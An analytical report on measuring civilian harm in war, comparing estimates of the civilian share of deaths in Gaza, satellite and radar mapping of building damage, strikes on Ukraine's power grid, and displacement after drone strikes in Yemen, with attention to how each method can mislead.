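Comparing death rates requires a count of living fighters, which exists for Gaza. An Israeli military database, discussed below, listed 47,653 members of armed groups and marked about 8,900 of them (19%) as dead by May 2025. The official death toll was then 53,000. If the other 44,100 dead were civilians, they were about 2% of Gaza's other 2.2 million people. Dividing 2% by 19% gives a ratio of roughly 0.11, whereas dividing civilian deaths by fighter deaths gives 5. On the scale that Ayoub and colleagues propose, 0.11 is "insufficient evidence"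 that civilians were an object of war, and 5 is far beyond the highest threshold.

The low value means that Israeli forces killed listed fighters at about nine times the rate at which they killed everyone else, so the killing was not random. But it doesn't show that they took much care, because fighters were such a small part of the population that even ten dead civilians for each dead fighter would have given a value of only about 0.22.

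Estimates of death rates also depend on the estimated size of the group. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* reports that eleven health workers died in the first week of the war. If Gaza had 17,109 health workers, the Palestinian statistics bureau's count, their risk of death was 0.64 times that of other adults. If it had 7,065, the health ministry's count, their risk was 1.53 times that of other adults. The size of most armed groups is even less certain, because they don't publish their numbers and they recruit during the war.

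### Counting the dead in Gaza

Calculating the civilian share of deaths in Gaza requires the total number of dead and the number of fighters among them, and these figures usually come from opposite sides of the war. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, publishes the names and ages of the dead without saying who was a fighter. Its total was 71,667 in late January 2026 and passed 73,000 in June, according to *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026).

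Israel disputed these totals for most of the war. In January 2026 Israeli media quoted senior military officials as accepting that about 70,000 Palestinians had died (Reuters, 2026). The military's spokesman replied that the reports "do not reflect official data" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*). The figure the officials accepted excludes bodies still under the rubble, which Hamas puts at another 10,000 (Fabian, *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas*).

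Independent researchers have checked the ministry's total in two ways, and both suggest that it is too low. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Gaza Mortality Survey, conducted between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Palestinian interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 places. In each one, they first listed everyone who had lived together on 6 October 2023, the day before the war, and then asked what had happened to each person. Starting from a fixed list makes it harder for several related families to report the same death.

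The households had 9,729 members on the eve of the war, not counting babies born later. Of these, 393 had died violently and 64 from other causes. The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled from those places to the south. Spagat and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the pre-war population by age, sex, home district and household size. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, or 3.4% of the population, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800 deaths. The ministry counted 49,090 over the same period.

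Each violent death in the sample stands for about 190 in the population, so a few unusual households can noticeably change the estimate. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Some of its interviews took place in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties, which could push the estimate up. Without that team's interviews, the estimate is 64,100 violent deaths, still about 30% above the official count.

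Other weaknesses probably push the estimate down. The survey misses families with no survivors, and people who stayed in the north may have died at higher rates than those who left. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality in the closed areas could raise their estimate by 7–27%. They also treat an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, capture–recapture, named after a way of counting wildlife. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. To estimate deaths, researchers use lists of names in place of catches.

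Suppose a hospital list has 600 names, a collection of obituaries has 400, and 240 names are in both. The hospitals recorded 240 of the 400 people with obituaries, or 60%. If they also recorded 60% of everyone who died, their 600 names imply 1,000 deaths. If only 120 names were in both, the hospitals' coverage would be 30% and the estimate would be 2,000, so a smaller overlap implies more unrecorded deaths.

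This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. If families who reach a hospital are also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. A third list lets researchers model some of these connections. Jamaluddine and colleagues used hospital records, an online survey by the health ministry and obituaries on social media to estimate 64,260 deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, according to *Gaza*, a summary that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published with the study. By that estimate, the ministry had missed about 41% of the deaths.

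Spagat and colleagues point out that the study was not fully independent of the official count, because two of its three lists came from the ministry, and that other plausible ways of modelling the overlap gave between 47,457 and 88,332 deaths. But their survey, which did not use the ministry's lists, found that the ministry had missed 35%. The official total was probably low by about a third or somewhat more.

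These totals cover only violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues also estimated 16,300 deaths from illness and other non-violent causes, compared with the 7,716 they would have expected from population projections over the same period without a war. The difference, about 8,540, is far below earlier projections of at least four indirect deaths for every violent one. It has probably grown since, because monitors declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025. Even if none of those 8,540 people were fighters, including them would only slightly raise the percentage of women, children, older people and other evident civilians, and no one could attribute a death from hunger or untreated kidney disease to a particular weapon.

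### How many of the dead were fighters

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports the ratios of civilian to militant deaths that Israeli officials have given. In December 2023, when the death toll was 16,000, an army spokesman told CNN that two civilians had died for every militant. In May 2024, when the toll was 35,000, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the ratio at about one to one.

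The reported number of dead fighters behind these ratios sometimes fell, which a running count should never do. A security official implied more than 10,000 in November 2023, but a military assessment gave 7,860 a month later. The army's figure fell from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 in October. An official security source told +972 Magazine that early totals relied on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" their units had killed.

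Commanders have reasons to exaggerate how many fighters they killed, and they often can't tell who the dead were. An intelligence source who accompanied troops told the magazine that "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." One battalion killed about 100 Palestinians in Rafah and recorded all of them as terrorists, but an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed.

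The 83% is based on figures that +972 Magazine, its Hebrew partner Local Call and the Guardian obtained from a classified database kept by Israeli military intelligence. The database lists 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. The journalists subtracted these 8,900 from the ministry's toll of 53,000 and divided the remainder by 53,000, which gives 83%. Counting only the certain deaths gives 86%.

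The database listed a death as certain only after an intelligence officer had attached a specific piece of evidence to the name, so this is much better evidence than a commander's estimate. But the "at least" in the headline is too strong. The journalists' own sources said the real number of dead fighters was probably higher, because the database leaves out members nobody could identify and people who fought without joining either group. If 17,000 fighters had died, as the army once said, the civilian share would be 68%.

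The civilian share could also be an underestimate, since the ministry's total was too low as well. If the ministry missed 35% of deaths, the true total in May 2025 was about 81,000. Civilians would then make up 89% of the dead if 8,900 were fighters, or 79% if 17,000 were. The military did not dispute the figures when the journalists first asked about them, but three weeks later it called them incorrect and gave no alternative.

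The highest widely quoted figure is that civilians were 15 of every 16 people Israel killed after it resumed the war in March 2025. Press reports attribute it to ACLED, an organisation that records violent events around the world, but ACLED's *Gaza after two years* (2025) doesn't contain it. *Gaza after two years* says that Israel claimed to have killed more than 2,100 operatives since 18 March, that ACLED's own data put the number closer to 1,100, and that more than 12,000 people had died. Using ACLED's count of operatives, the civilian share is about 91%.

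The Guardian made the calculation in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran, as *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel*. It divided ACLED's 1,100 by a larger total, the more than 16,000 deaths the United Nations had published for the period. The two totals may differ because of delays in recording. Epstein notes in *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll* that the official toll jumped on 19 March, 23 March and 27 April 2025 as officials processed reports from relatives. Some people the ministry added to its list after 18 March may therefore have died months before.

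ACLED's figure of 1,100 is uncertain. It relies on Israeli military reports that give a time, place or operation for the deaths, and leaves out totals without these details. This removes inflated claims, but probably also some real deaths. The figure also includes Hamas political figures, many of whom lawyers would count as civilians. Using Israel's figure of 2,100 instead lowers the civilian share to about 83%.

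| Source of the number of fighters | Deaths up to | Fighters | All deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu | May 2024 | Half | 35,000 | 50% |
| Israeli estimate in January 2026 | January 2026 | 25,000 | 71,667 | 65% |
| Israeli army spokesman | December 2023 | One third | 16,000 | 67% |
| Israeli database, certain and probable | May 2025 | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| Israeli database, certain only | May 2025 | 7,330 | 53,000 | 86% |
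| ACLED, since March 2025 | September 2025 | 1,100 | 12,000 | 91% |
| ACLED with the UN total, since March 2025 | September 2025 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 93% |

All Israel News' *Gaza death toll* gives the Israeli estimate of around 25,000 dead fighters and says the military was still working out how many of the dead were civilians. Before the ceasefire of October 2025, the army had claimed at least 22,000 dead fighters. The Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* concluded that this would mean more than three dead civilians for each fighter. The correct ratio is 2.3, because the total of 71,667 dead includes the 22,000 fighters, who must be subtracted before dividing.

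Most of the disagreement is about how many of the dead were fighters. Israel's public claims and its own database differ on this by a factor of two or more, while the Israeli officials who spoke in January accepted roughly the ministry's total death toll. The database is the best single source because it relies on evidence about named people, but it gives only a minimum number of fighters killed. A civilian share between 70% and 90% for the whole war would be consistent with the database and the known undercounts on both sides.

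Comparisons with other wars are looser still. Khorram-Manesh and colleagues list civilian shares from 13% in Yemen to 87–88% in the Persian Gulf War of 1990–91. The figures come from different sources, and because the Gulf War was so short, its estimate of at least 142,000 dead civilians probably includes people who died of its after-effects. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, told +972 Magazine that since 1989 civilians had made up a larger share of the dead than in Gaza only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and the siege of Mariupol. Pettersson added that a single city or battle within a longer war can have a share as high as Gaza's. Gaza is small and crowded, and whether to compare it with whole countries or with besieged cities is a matter of judgement.

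### What age and sex can show

Because each side distrusts the other's count of fighters, many writers use the percentage of women, children and older people among the dead. It was 56.2% in the survey by Spagat and colleagues, 54.0% in the ministry's data for the same period, and 59.1% among the 28,257 deaths for which Jamaluddine and colleagues had an age and a sex. The close agreement between the survey and the ministry's data is good evidence that the ministry did not invent dead women and children. It also supports Hicks and Spagat's argument about percentages, since the ministry missed about a third of the deaths but still reported nearly the same percentage.

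This percentage isn't the civilian share, because most adult men are civilians too. The survey estimates that 32,900 men aged 18 to 64 died violently. If all of them were fighters, and nobody else was, the civilian share would be 56%. If only the 8,900 people in the Israeli database were fighters, it would be 88%. The two figures differ because they classify 24,000 men among the 75,200 dead differently, and data on age and sex alone can't show which of those men were fighters.

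The missing people make little difference to the lower figure. Most of the 12,200 are men, but even if all of them had died, women, children and older people would still be 52.2% of the dead.

The ages and sexes of the dead give some information when compared with those of the population. Men over 18 made up about 30% of Gaza's population before the war, and men aged 18 to 64 made up 44% of the violent deaths. Either Israeli forces killed many fighters, or civilian men were in more danger than civilian women, or both.

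In their model, Ayoub and colleagues assume that civilian men die at the same rate as women and that any additional men killed are combatants. Applying this roughly to the survey gives a middle estimate. About 16,600 women aged 18 to 64 died, and Gaza has about as many adult men as women. The 16,300 additional men who died would then be combatants, and the civilian share would be 78%.

However, the method counts too many of the dead as combatants. Ayoub and colleagues compared its results for the wars of 2008–09 and 2014 with those of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation that investigated each death individually. In both wars, the model attributed substantially more deaths to combatants than B'Tselem did. The researchers suggest this is because men face more danger even as civilians, for example when they go out to find food for their families.

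The survey shows a hint of the same pattern among children. In the sample, 31 boys and 11 girls aged 12 to 17 died violently, although the survey covered about as many girls as boys. Some of the older boys may have been fighting, but others had probably been outdoors more than the girls. Among children aged 5 to 11, who were surely not fighters, 23 boys and 16 girls died violently, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

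If civilian men faced more danger than women, fewer than 16,300 fighters died and the civilian share was above 78%. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, because the survey's figure for men could be 5,000 too high or too low. Replacing such assumptions with evidence requires investigating each death, as B'Tselem does, to find out who the person was and what they were doing when they died. This takes years, and families and comrades may not want to answer.

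### What a perfect count would leave out

If investigators finished that work and established that 80% of the dead in Gaza were civilians, the figure would still combine deaths from bombs, shells, rifle fire and drones. ACLED attributes more than 9,500 of the deaths after March 2025 to airstrikes. It also counts more than 1,300 people who died while seeking aid at or near distribution centres, most of them because Israeli troops fired at them. Software proposed some of the airstrike targets, but a list of the dead by name and age does not show which ones.

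A change in the civilian share over time is also hard to trace to a weapon. The share seems to have risen from about 83% for the war up to May 2025 to about 91% after the fighting resumed in March 2025, though the two figures come from different counting methods and may not be comparable. A change in weapons or looser rules on civilian deaths could explain the rise, but so could a drop in the number of fighters within reach, which would raise the share even if Israeli forces attacked civilians as often as before. ACLED reports that Hamas moved most of its fighters out of the areas under Israeli control, and that Palestinian groups fought about 65% fewer battles than in the six months before the January 2025 ceasefire.

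The share also combines civilians misidentified as soldiers with bystanders killed in attacks on real soldiers. If drones kill 100 people, 30 of them civilians, the share is 30% whether the software misidentified 30 farmers or the explosions killed 30 people standing near correctly identified soldiers. Better recognition would save the farmers but not the bystanders. Protecting the bystanders would take a smaller charge or a longer wait before the attack. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to know whom the weapon was aimed at each time, as well as who died.

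## Damage to buildings, services and daily life

Casualty counts leave out people who survive unhurt but lose their home, their heating or their village. In April 2026 the UN (2026) reported that more than 1.2 million people in Gaza, almost 60% of the population, had lost their homes, which is more than sixteen times the official number of dead. Weapons can also differ more in this kind of harm than in the number of people they kill. A heavy bomb and a small drone might kill the same two people in a block of flats, but only the bomb would make everyone else there homeless.

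### Grading buildings from photographs

Most damage figures for Gaza come from UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre. Its analysts compare wartime satellite photographs, in which each pixel covers 30 to 50 centimetres, with older ones, and give each damaged structure one of four grades. A destroyed building has lost at least half its structure. A severely damaged one has lost its roof, or another part has visibly collapsed. A moderately damaged one has a damaged roof and large debris around it. The lowest grade, possible damage, covers buildings with only traces of rubble beside them, buildings surrounded by damaged ones, and cases where the analyst is unsure. Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025) note in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War* that the grades describe what is visible from above and have no basis in structural engineering.

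In July 2025 UNOSAT counted 192,812 damaged structures in Gaza, about 78% of the total. This count includes 31,429 structures in the lowest grade, possibly damaged. Without them, the share would be about 65%. UNOSAT introduced this grade in its April 2024 survey, when its count of damaged buildings rose by 39% in a month, and later added it to the earlier surveys to make the series consistent.

The headline share of damaged structures also becomes less informative as a war goes on. According to UNOSAT (2025), that share had risen only from 78% to 81% by October 2025, but the number of destroyed structures had risen by 21%, from 102,067 to 123,464. Many buildings that were already damaged had collapsed. Global Issues' *Gaza: Destruction of buildings rises by nearly 10 per cent since ceasefire* (2026) reports that after the October 2025 ceasefire the number of destroyed structures rose by 9%,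 while the damaged share rose by one point, to 82%.

UNOSAT estimates lost homes by combining the damage grades with 2017 data on the number of homes in each building. It counts every home in a destroyed or severely damaged building, half of those in a moderately damaged one and a fifth of those in a possibly damaged one. A moderately damaged block of 20 flats therefore counts as ten damaged homes, however many of the flats are still occupied.

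Grading hundreds of thousands of buildings by eye usually takes about a month per survey. The *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 29 July 2026* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), still gave the damage figure for the previous October, although newer photographs dated from 16 June. OCHA's September snapshot gave the June figure.

### Detecting damage by radar

Radar is faster and cheaper. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites send radio waves to the ground and record the echo, day or night and through cloud. Anyone can download the images for free. An unchanged building returns almost the same echo on each satellite pass. Researchers measure the similarity of two echoes as coherence, which runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). When a building collapses, its coherence with earlier images drops.

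Coherence also drops for harmless reasons, such as growing crops or wet soil, and these drops are hard to tell apart from damage. Scher and Van Den Hoek used 321 images of Gaza. They compared each of 61 wartime images with about two dozen images from before the war, and averaged the results for every 40-metre square of ground. They then repeated the calculation with an image from about a year earlier in place of each wartime one, to find what was normal for that square in that season. Coherence falls slowly as the time between two images grows, even in peacetime, so they gave both sets of comparisons the same spread of time gaps.

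They flagged a square as damaged if its coherence had fallen by more than a fixed amount and was more than two standard deviations below its pre-war average. If a square averaged 0.70 before the war with a standard deviation of 0.08, a fall to 0.40 would be nearly four standard deviations and would meet the second condition. The same drop would not meet it for a square of farmland with a standard deviation of 0.20. They then laid the flagged squares over a map of 330,079 buildings that volunteers had drawn from pre-war photographs, and counted a building as damaged if flagged squares covered at least 99% of it.

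By the end of October 2024 the method had flagged 191,263 buildings as damaged, or 57.9% of the total. In the first six weeks of the war it found about 2,300 newly damaged buildings a day. During the short ceasefire of November 2023 the rate fell by 78%. In Rafah, the damaged share rose from 17.8% in mid-March 2024 to 40.9% less than two months after Israeli ground forces entered in May.

The study's method detected 86.2% of UNOSAT's damage locations in areas where radar works well. When Scher and Van Den Hoek ran it on peacetime images to measure false alarms, it correctly found no damage in 98.8% of cases. The abstract mistakenly gives the average of these two figures, 92.5%, as the share of UNOSAT's damage that the method detected. The method detected 74.8% of all UNOSAT's damage locations, including those in farmland and thinly built areas. It was also much weaker early in the war. In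 areas suited to radar, it detected 56% of the locations that UNOSAT had marked by 15 October 2023, compared with 92% of those marked by early September 2024.

UNOSAT's labels are also an imperfect standard, because nobody has checked them on the ground in Gaza. In one test after an earthquake, similar labels missed 26.8% of the damaged buildings, mostly because the damage was not visible from above. Radar can sometimes detect a cracked or leaning wall under an intact roof, so some of the buildings that only radar flagged were probably damaged. Scher and Van Den Hoek combined the two sources and estimated that more than 214,000 buildings were damaged, about 64% of the total.

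The percentage depends heavily on how many buildings Gaza had to begin with. UNOSAT's published figures imply a total of about 247,000 structures, fewer than the 330,079 on the volunteers' map. The 191,263 buildings that the radar flagged would be 77% of UNOSAT's total, instead of 58% of the volunteers'. UNOSAT doesn't publish its building outlines, so outsiders can't reconcile the totals.

A radar method that works well in one city may also do worse in another. Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, compared images taken only 12 days apart to date destruction more precisely. After the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour, their method found all but one of the buildings that experts had recorded as destroyed. With the same settings, it found only 43% of the buildings recorded as destroyed in central Mariupol, and 62% after they adjusted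 it to local data. They suggest the harbour's large buildings were unusually easy to classify. They also warn the method misses lighter damage and can mistake construction or snow for destruction.

### What the maps leave out

A map of damaged buildings doesn't show which weapon did the damage, because bombs, shells, ground fighting and demolition all lower coherence. UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, received reports that schools and UN buildings had been demolished in areas under Israeli control after the ceasefire, but could not verify the reports. Bulldozers and demolition charges may therefore have caused some of the 9% rise in destroyed structures.

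The maps also understate the harm done by small weapons compared with large ones. A 227-kilogram bomb, one of the types Israel has used most in Gaza, can destroy exposed structures within about 31 metres, which is roughly the scale the radar method can detect. A small drone that flies through a window and kills a family may leave the roof and walls standing, so neither method would be likely to record the attack. If an army replaced its bombs with small drones, the mapped damage would fall even if more civilians died.

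Radar images can date damage only to the interval between one image and the next. In Gaza, images were taken on 22 and 29 November 2023, and the ceasefire began on the 24th, so the interval that covers the start of the ceasefire also includes two days of bombing. At the earlier rate of 2,300 buildings a day, a week's interval would contain about 16,000 newly damaged buildings, far too many to match to individual strikes. Barthelme, Scher and colleagues (2026), in *InSAR+*, acknowledge that precise timing is often unavailable and are testing methods that learn from intervals instead of dates.

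The radar method also records each square only as damaged or undamaged, so it misses repeated damage to the same place, which was common in Gaza. Rinaldo, Alazzeh and colleagues (2026), in *The destruction of Gaza*, divided the territory into 441 squares of one square kilometre and found that the average square had new damage in about 15 different weeks of the first year.

A map of damage cannot establish whether an attack was lawful, because that depends on what the attacker knew and expected. A collapsed block of flats looks the same whether fighters were using it or the attacker had the wrong address.

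### Services and structures

Damage to a building and the loss of a service need separate measures, because a house can stand intact with no water or power. OCHA's September 2026 figures for Gaza list 90% of energy infrastructure as destroyed and 76% of underground water networks as damaged. Satellite images could not show a broken pipe under a road. Most of OCHA's figures come from an assessment of damage as of October 2025, which came out six months later.

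Light at night is a rough measure of whether people have electricity and are using it. Rinaldo and colleagues compared the brightness of damaged and undamaged squares in Gaza before and after the war began. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Afterwards the damaged squares lost 68.5% of their light on average, beyond any loss in the undamaged ones. In the week of the November 2023 ceasefire, light in the damaged squares rose by about a quarter from its wartime level, though a week was too short for much rebuilding. Rinaldo and colleagues suggest that aid lorries brought fuel for generators and that some people went home. Part of the darkness therefore came from fuel shortages and residents leaving, which a count of damaged buildings would not show.

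The body of the paper reports that 82% of the square kilometres in Gaza had at least some damage, though some had lost only a fraction of a percent of their built-up area. Its abstract states instead that 82% of each square kilometre had been damaged. UNOSAT's figure for June 2026 is also 82%, but it is the share of structures damaged.

### Attacks on Ukraine's power system

The clearest evidence that harm to services can far exceed harm to structures comes from Ukraine. Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on central heating systems over the winter of 2025–26, according to UN News' *UN details humanitarian toll of strikes on Ukrainian power industry* (2026). The UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that civilians at times had electricity for only a couple of hours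 a day. Many went without heating for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C. Ukraine also attacked power and heating plants in Russia's Belgorod region, reportedly causing outages.

The attacks resumed in the autumn. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that after the strikes of 13 October 2026, President Zelensky said 26 energy sites had suffered significant damage and at least 600,000 people had no power. In one week of November, Russian strikes damaged ten facilities around Kyiv belonging to DTEK, a private power company. Repairs took four days, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026).

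With ten facilities damaged and 203,000 families without power, the average is roughly 20,000 families per facility, though damage from earlier attacks may have caused some of the outages. A missile that destroys a house makes one family homeless, and one that destroys a block of flats makes perhaps a hundred homeless. A single hit on a substation can cut power to everyone it supplies, which may be a whole town.

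Harm also spreads beyond the area that a damaged site supplies. When power stations produce too little for the whole country, the authorities ration electricity everywhere, and people hundreds of kilometres from the damage lose power for part of each day. In early November three Russian drones attacked a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear power plant depends on, and the plant had to reduce its output, according to h.ua's *Російські атаки спричинили знеструмлення в 12 областях України* (2026). OHCHR reports that the power cuts also disrupted water in multi-storey buildings, health care and schools, and that some people left their homes.

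A count of sites hit leaves out how long the outages last. If all 203,000 families were without power for the four days that repairs took, they lost 812,000 family-days of electricity. If a family whose house is destroyed needs three years to find a permanent home, the outage equals the time lost by about 740 such families. The comparison is crude, because a family without power still has a home and belongings, but it puts a short outage for many people and a long loss for a few on the same scale.

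Repeated attacks make the duration of an outage hard to define. Inter Press Service reported that about 5,635 apartment buildings in Kyiv had no heating after strikes on the night of 19 January 2026, and that 80% of them had only recently regained it after an attack on 9 January. A monitor could record two short outages for those buildings, or one long outage with a brief interruption.

These figures can't show how much of the harm drones caused. The attack of 3 November combined ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, and both jet-powered and propeller-driven drones, as Culverwell (2026) reports in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine sorts casualties by weapon, but attributes energy damage only to missiles and drones together. The drones are also weak evidence about autonomy, because a substation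 does not move and a long-range drone can fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch.

OHCHR concluded that Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy system appear to have violated basic principles of humanitarian law. A UN commission called them crimes against humanity in October 2026, according to Ukrinform's *В ООН назвали атаки РФ на енергетику України злочинами проти людяності* (2026).

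### Who leaves after a drone strike

Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, measured a harm that building damage and casualty lists don't show. They used records of more than 12 billion calls and texts from about 6 million customers of a Yemeni phone company between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record gives the time and the towers that handled the call, so a series of records from one phone shows roughly how far its owner travelled. The United States carried out 108 reported drone strikes in Yemen in that period. The study analysed 74 and excluded 34 in rural areas without phone coverage.

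The researchers counted people as exposed if they used a phone within 15 miles (24 kilometres) of a strike around the time it happened. For each day from a week before the strike to three weeks after, they compared how far exposed people travelled with how far those people had travelled two days before it. People near a target can't know when a strike is coming, so a sudden change on the day is probably due to the strike. Movement did not change noticeably in the days before, which supports this.

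On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled 6.47 kilometres further than usual, a rise of 24%. Three weeks later they were still travelling about 2.5 kilometres more per day. About 4,500 people, or 5.3% of those exposed, left the area for at least a day. Half of them were home within five days, but about a quarter, over 1,000 people, stayed away for more than a month. That was 2.7 times the number of militants targeted.

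People fled even after strikes that killed no civilians, which made up nearly 90% of the strikes according to press-based records. *Hidden Costs of Precision*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article by the same researchers, describes a March 2012 strike near the town of Ja'ar that reportedly killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and no civilians. About one in twenty of the people nearby left within 24 hours. A strike that killed ten civilians displaced about 41 more people for over a month than one that killed none.

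The evidence that people moved on the day of a strike is strong, but the evidence that they stayed away is somewhat weaker, because other events had more time to affect where people were. The strikes peaked in 2012, during Yemeni army offensives against al-Qaeda. Bertolotti and colleagues checked that the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations, but nearby fighting by the Yemeni army could also have kept people from returning.

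The study's least certain claim is that drones disrupt life more than other violence. It compares the strikes with only five other events, including a factory explosion and an attack on a police academy. Those events displaced 1.7% of exposed people on average, and nobody for more than 30 days. But after three of them, movement on the day rose by 84%, 52% and 38%, more than the 24% after drone strikes. The people exposed were also very different. The rise after drone strikes was 6.47 kilometres, which implies that people near them normally travelled about 27 kilometres a day. The same calculation gives five to nine kilometres for people near the other events. The drone strikes probably hit more rural areas, where people travel further and may find it easier to stay with relatives elsewhere.

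Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that people fled because they feared another strike from an aircraft they could not see. People might be more afraid of a weapon that picks its own targets, or they might not know the difference. The aircraft over Yemen had human pilots, so the study can't show which is true. The same method would work for autonomous weapons if researchers had phone records and a list of when and where each weapon attacked.

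The other measures of damage lack such a list. Bertolotti and colleagues started from known drone strikes and looked for their effects, whereas mapmakers and power companies start from the damage and would have to work out which weapon caused it.

| Measure | Unit | Source | Delay | Can harm be tied to a weapon type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grading | Building, in four grades | UNOSAT | About a month, sometimes longer | No |
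| Radar coherence | Building, damaged or not | Scher and Van Den Hoek | Hours after an image, with images about a week apart | No |
| Light at night | Brightness per square kilometre | Rinaldo and colleagues | Nightly readings, but the study appeared 19 months after they ended | No |
| Assessment of services | Percentage of a network damaged or destroyed | OCHA | Six months | No |
| Power outages | Sites damaged, and people or families without power | Ukrainian officials and power companies | Days | Rarely, because missiles and drones strike together |
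| Attacks on the energy system | Attack on a facility | OHCHR | About a month after the period covered | Only to missiles and drones combined |
| Phone records | Kilometres travelled, people displaced | Bertolotti and colleagues | 13 years | Yes, to remotely piloted drones |

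## Harm per strike and harm in total

The number of civilians that a weapon kills or injures in a war is the product of three numbers: how many strikes armies carry out with it, the chance that a strike harms any civilians, and the average number of civilian casualties in the strikes that do.

*Civilian casualties = strikes × chance that a strike harms civilians × casualties per harmful strike*

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes with an old weapon. One strike in ten harms civilians, and each of those causes three casualties on average, so the total is 30. The air force then switches to a new weapon that harms civilians in only 3% of strikes, with an average of 1.5 casualties in each of those. Average harm per strike falls by 85%, from 0.3 casualties to 0.045. But the new weapon is cheap, and the air force uses it 1,000 times, so total casualties rise by half, to 45. The total would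 have fallen only if the air force had carried out fewer than about 667 strikes.

The formula is true by definition, but separating its three numbers is useful because they change for different reasons. Better target recognition makes a harmful strike less likely. A smaller warhead mainly reduces the casualties when a strike harms someone. The number of strikes depends on things that have little to do with accuracy, such as the price of the weapon, the danger to its crew and how many targets the staff can find.

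*Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) gives two counts of civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, counted 383 strikes, of which 75 (20%) killed civilians. Those 75 strikes killed 416 civilians, or about 5.5 each. The New America Foundation, an American think tank, counted 258 civilian deaths in 32 of 370 strikes, but it did not know whether another 198 of the dead were civilians.

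Lewis and Vavrichek count those 198 as civilians because the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This raises the think tank's civilian total to 456 and the share of strikes that killed civilians from 9% to 20%, but lowers the average number of civilians killed in those strikes from 8.1 to 6.1. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* objects that the presumption binds soldiers before they fire and isn't evidence of who the dead were. It is very unlikely that all 198 were civilians, so the true figures probably lie between the two versions.

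Civilian deaths can fall even when the number of strikes rises. *The Precision of Drones* (Barela and Plaw, 2016) averages three databases for the American campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where drones carried out about 95% of the strikes. Between 2009 and 2010, strikes rose from 55 to 117, but the minimum number of civilian deaths fell from 94 to 42 because deaths per strike fell by 79%. By 2015 there were 45 strikes and two or three civilian deaths. The aircraft account for only part of this decline, since American rules also changed in these years. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that a stricter standard prevented about two casualties per strike in Pakistan.

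### Replaced attacks and added attacks

A count of strikes doesn't show how many would have happened anyway with another weapon. In the invented example, the new weapon caused 45 casualties in 1,000 strikes, which is 15% as many per strike as the old weapon. It therefore lowers the total if more than 15% of its strikes replace old ones. If the air force would otherwise have carried out 100 strikes with the old weapon, only 10% of the new strikes are replacements, and the new weapon adds 15 casualties. If an offensive had begun and the air force would have needed 400 strikes with the old weapon, those would have caused 120 casualties, so the new weapon prevented 75. The observed record is the same in both cases.

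This calculation assumes that one new strike destroys as much as one old strike, but a drone with a small charge may destroy less. If it took seven drones to destroy what one bomb used to destroy, the drones would cause 0.315 casualties for each bomb they replaced. That is slightly more than the bomb caused, so total casualties would rise even if the air force attacked no new targets.

The same question arises for the American drone campaigns. A reader commenting on a 2016 post at Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, asked whether the United States would have carpet-bombed Pakistan and Yemen without drones, or left most of those places alone and sent in special forces for the most valuable targets. If it would have left them alone, few of the civilian deaths there would have happened without drones, however precise the drones were.

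Some features of drones make additional attacks likely. Lewis and Vavrichek note that drones let a government find and strike people in another country without putting troops on the ground, and with less open infringement of that country's sovereignty. Losing a drone also does not leave a pilot in enemy hands. *Playing a blinder*, a collection of posts from the war and geography blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes Ann Rogers, who argues similarly about Israel's 2014 war in Gaza that drones draw more potential targets into a war because they can watch for long periods, and that forces use them more often because they are accurate and carry little risk. The blog objects that Rogers takes the Israeli military at its word about how carefully it chose targets.

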